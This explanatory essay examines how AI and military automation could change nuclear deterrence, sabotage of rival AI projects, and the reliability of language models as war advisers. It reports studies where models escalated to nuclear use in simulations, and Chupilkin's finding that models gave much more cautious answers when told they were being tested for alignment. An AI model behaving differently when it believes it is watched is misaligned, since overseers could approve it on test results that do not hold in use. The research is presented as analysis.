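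Even a small mistake about how automated militaries affect the risk of nuclear war could be terrible. Suppose machines would spare 50,000 soldiers in a war between nuclear powers, and a full nuclear exchange would kill a billion people. If using machines raised the chance of that exchange by more than 1 in 20,000, it would cause more deaths on average than it prevented. Machines that made nuclear war even slightly less likely would save far more lives that way than by replacing soldiers.

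### If AI could find or stop nuclear missiles

Retaliation deters an attacker only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Governments hide some of theirs in submarines and on trucks that move around. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI might make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, locate every mobile launcher, or help to build a missile defense that stops whatever is left. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.)

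Suppose a country has 200 warheads, each on its own mobile launcher. If a rival can destroy 90 percent of the launchers and intercept 80 percent of the remaining missiles, about four warheads get through, and the rival has only a 2 percent chance of escaping unhit. If it can destroy 99 percent and intercept 95 percent, that chance rises to about 90 percent. A sensible leader would still not accept a 10 percent chance of losing a city for a minor gain, but might accept it in a desperate crisis.

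This calculation assumes that each launcher escapes independently of the others. If an error made the tracking software miss one type of truck, dozens of launchers might survive together. No one could test the software against a real enemy beforehand. Hendrycks and his co-authors also don't show that any of these capabilities is close. The United States used up about two-thirds of its best Patriot interceptors in 2026 against Iran, a much weaker opponent than Russia or China.

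Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never came. A country that thought its launchers were visible could build more or add decoys, but it could also plan to fire as soon as its radars detected an apparent attack, before anyone had confirmed it. Better detection would weaken the main restraint on starting a large war, and a plan to fire on an unconfirmed warning would leave less time to stop one that began by mistake.

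### Nuclear threats that a computer would carry out

A government that fears a surprise attack can also let a machine help it retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this, known as Dead Hand. Once officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

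Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether full automation would also make nuclear threats more useful to an aggressor. Starting a nuclear war over a small country would be suicidal, so when a leader threatens it, the other side may suspect a bluff. A computer will carry out its instructions even if the result is suicidal. Giving it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, because the other driver can see that you will not swerve.

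Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version each, but the members of Parliament (MPs) read both because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

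| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking Russian forces anyway | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

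In the first experiment, 20 percent of people who read the automated threat strongly opposed attacking the Russian forces, compared with 11 percent of those who read that Putin kept control. The second experiment left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why the automated threat's effect on support for an attack was less clear.

Puzzlingly, the MPs were more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to something so unusual. The MPs also saw both versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

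Together, the experiments give moderate evidence that an automated threat would make some people more willing to back down. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis Putin would have trouble proving this, because he could announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a way to stop it.

Even if the threat worked, and made the war less intense by discouraging NATO from striking back, it would protect an invasion that had already begun. An aggressor who expected this would have more reason to invade. If both sides switched on such systems, neither leader could stop a launch after a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error, and he did not report it as an attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues,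 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have promised in some form that humans will keep control of the decision, but other countries cannot easily check these promises.

### Sabotage as a way to deter a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that great powers will also have something new to deter, the building of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built and controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the country to keep control.

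They argue that rivals could do this fairly easily, because the largest AI projects depend on huge data centers that are hard to hide or protect. Every government would know that its rivals could wreck such a project before it finished, so none would try to get far ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their proposed ladder of responses has five steps:

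1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing, for example by hacking its developers' phones.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data center or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

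Governments would have to maintain this deterrent, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side to tell the other what it would attack and why, to build large data centers far from cities, and to allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They expect few countries to put data centers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could still get in.

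*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers several possible futures for AI, including one in which rival governments sabotage each other's projects. It points out that this situation would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Satellites can find a data center but cannot show what its computers are doing. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project spread across several ordinary data centers, or attack a harmless one for fear that it was dangerous.

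Detection could also come too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI might eventually do AI research by itself and compress ten years of progress into one. If a spy agency then needed six weeks to understand a breakthrough and get approval for an attack, the rival would meanwhile make as much progress as it once made in almost 14 months. A cautious government would want to act before this acceleration began, when the evidence was weakest and the rival could most plausibly claim it was only improving a commercial product.

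The proposal depends heavily on secret sabotage and hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that better surveillance could make the sabotage impossible and better computer security could defeat the hackers. That would leave only missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A nuclear-armed country might treat a missile strike on its territory as the start of a war, even if the attacker said the strike had a limited purpose.

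The campaign against Iran's nuclear program suggests that covert sabotage may lead to open attack. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined perhaps 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and continued enriching. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Attackers might have to sabotage an AI project repeatedly too, since its researchers would still know how to build the system. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking it was much safer than attacking China or the United States would be.

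If deterrence by sabotage worked, it would mainly limit governments' aims by leading them to give up on total dominance. It might also prevent some wars by giving a worried government a less drastic option than invasion. But the last two steps on the ladder are acts of war, so the policy could also start a war. American and Chinese developers continued to build stronger AI through 2026. Either the threat has not yet deterred them, or neither government thinks the other is close enough to superintelligence to justify carrying it out.

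### When every machine runs the same software

Governments may also hesitate because they do not trust their own machines, which can fail without being attacked. In February 2007 six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation and several other systems when they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan. They followed their refueling aircraft back to Hawaii, and engineers fixed the software within about two days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

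Soldiers differ from one another, so one mistake rarely disables them all. If an army has 10,000 drones and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on the first day of a war, it will lose about 100 and almost certainly no more than 150. If the drones instead share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of disabling all of them, the average loss is still 100, but the army will lose either none or all 10,000. A government could easily accept the first risk, but it might lose the country if the shared flaw disabled every drone.

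Hacking makes a shared flaw more likely to matter, because an enemy will be looking for it. By late 2026 the strongest AI models could find unknown flaws in software and break into well-defended test networks without human help. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to repair every important flaw on every machine, while an attacker may need only one. Some machines in the field are also hard to update, particularly if the enemy is jamming their radio links.

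A government that knew this might be more cautious. It could not be sure its army would work, and could not test it fully without showing the enemy how it behaved. This doubt would do more to discourage governments from starting wars, especially wars they did not have to fight, than to shorten wars already under way, since each side would learn within days whether its machines worked.

The same weakness could also make a government rush to attack. A hidden flaw is useful only until the enemy finds and repairs it, so whoever knows about one has a reason to use it soon. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack did not win the war, but its timing suggests that such a weapon is most valuable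 just before an invasion.

A hidden software flaw is most dangerous when war costs little. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, each side won with probability 0.55 if it attacked first. Suppose a secret way into the enemy's software raises this to 0.7 for whichever side attacks first. If war costs each side 0.2, each wants at least 0.5 of the prize, so only an equal split keeps both from attacking. If machines have cut the cost to 0.02, each side wants at least 0.68, and no split can satisfy both.

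Whether fear of hacking makes a government cautious or quick to attack probably depends on how well its forces could recover. A government that could switch to a backup system within hours would have little reason to attack just because it might lose its machines. It could also divide its drones among four separately written programs. If each program had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four would fail together would be 1 in 100 million. But the government would have to pay four teams, and some of the programs would probably share parts, as most software does.

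Machines could also fail by reacting to one another. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about $1 trillion in value within minutes. Share prices soon recovered, but if two automated forces set each other off in the same way, people would die before anyone could intervene. Commanders can reduce this danger by requiring human approval for attacks beyond a certain size, but their machines would then respond more slowly than the enemy's.

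### Whether AI advisers would prevent miscalculation

If governments often go to war because they misjudge their chances, better advice might prevent some wars. An AI adviser could read far more intelligence than any official, and it would not be tired or angry during a crisis. *RUSI's AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from a British defense institute, argues that an AI adviser would be most useful for showing leaders the many paths a crisis could take, rather than predicting which one it will take. Researchers have not tested this use much, and have mostly asked language models to choose what a country should do.

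The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had discouraging results. The researchers simulated 14 days of interaction between eight invented countries. In each run, the same language model controlled all eight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

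All five models escalated at first, and all built up their countries' armed forces. Violence was uncommon but sometimes came suddenly. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose non-nuclear violence 2 percent of the time and nuclear attacks 0.2 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose neither. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks 7 percent of the time, once with the explanation, "We have it! Let's use it."

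These models are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer ones. The countries in these simulations armed against one another even though they all had the same AI adviser, which one might hope would help governments understand each other better.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more demanding test in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models played 21 games in seven kinds of crisis, including a dispute over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

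| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games between AI models, according to *King's College London's Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

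GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, leaders often feel that time is running out in a crisis, and an adviser that seemed cautious in tests without deadlines might become much less cautious under that pressure.

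The games also had features that pushed toward war. Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this happened at least once in 86 percent of games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, so they are weak evidence of how far the model would escalate by choice. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that behaved unpredictably may only have been playing its assigned role.

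Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use when they asked models for a single recommendation. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers to those 76. The models chose to threaten nuclear force far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

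The two studies suggest that how readily a model escalates depends heavily on the setting. Payne's models had opponents, a history of broken promises and a game to win, all of which are absent when a model answers a single question about a crisis. Real advisory use would fall somewhere between these settings, because officials would consult the model repeatedly but make the decisions themselves.

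### How easily the advice changes

The least disputed finding is that models often change their advice when nothing important has changed. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent of the escalation questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers, there is a 67 percent chance that it will do so at least once in five attempts.

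The language in which a model is consulted can also change its advice. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a country that could win a board game by launching nuclear weapons at an opponent that had none. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language. These rates don't show what models would advise in a crisis between nuclear powers, because the opponent could not retaliate and the instructions treated the attack as a move in a game. But allies who consulted the same model in different languages might get different advice.

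*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) bears most directly on the costs that once restrained war. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He described five features of the war as either high or low and tried every combination. The average score was about 21, so the models mostly opposed the war.

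The probability of success affected the models' answers most, more than three times as much as military deaths and almost four times as much as economic cost. Civilian deaths mattered more than either but less than success. If these weights carried over into real advice, an AI adviser would give relatively little weight to the costs that automation changes and a lot to whether the war could be won. A president with a strong machine army would then hear fewer objections. However, the models were given only the words "low" and "high", and they might have responded more strongly to a forecast of 500,000 dead soldiers.

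Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that someone was testing them for alignment with human values. The average score fell to about 7, and civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models. He does not think this proves that any model was deceptive. But a government could approve a model for its caution in a test and get different advice in use.

This sensitivity can also help. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training. Telling it to think about ways to calm the situation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and stopped it from choosing nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict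 the use of such models in national security. But they tested only one model, and an official who wanted a more aggressive adviser could presumably get one just as easily by changing the instructions.

### What role-play can show about real advice

Few of these studies compared the models with people, so it is hard to say whether AI advisers would be worse than human ones. One exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

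The simulated discussions were much less like real ones. The imaginary advisers hardly disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Disagreement can be the most useful part of advice. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers first favored bombing the Soviet missile sites, and he chose a naval blockade after several days of argument. Newer models may simulate debate better, but a government would have to test this before replacing its advisers with a single program.

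*War on the Rocks' When the world's at stake* (2026) objects that games between models are weak evidence about nuclear crises, which humans still control. The objection is fair if someone uses the games to predict how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war, but the games are more useful for finding faults in the models. If a model becomes more warlike when it faces a deadline or answers in English, its buyers should know this before they rely on it. A better test of a model's effect on war would be to give officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions.

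Good advice could keep a government from starting a war by mistake, or persuade it to limit its aims by showing that larger ones were out of reach. It could also shorten a war by persuading the losing side to stop earlier. But advice can do this only if the leader wants to hear it. American officials said in March 2022 that President Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going. An AI adviser might have told him, since it has no career to protect. But Putin would have chosen who built it, what information it received and whether to replace it when he disliked its answers.
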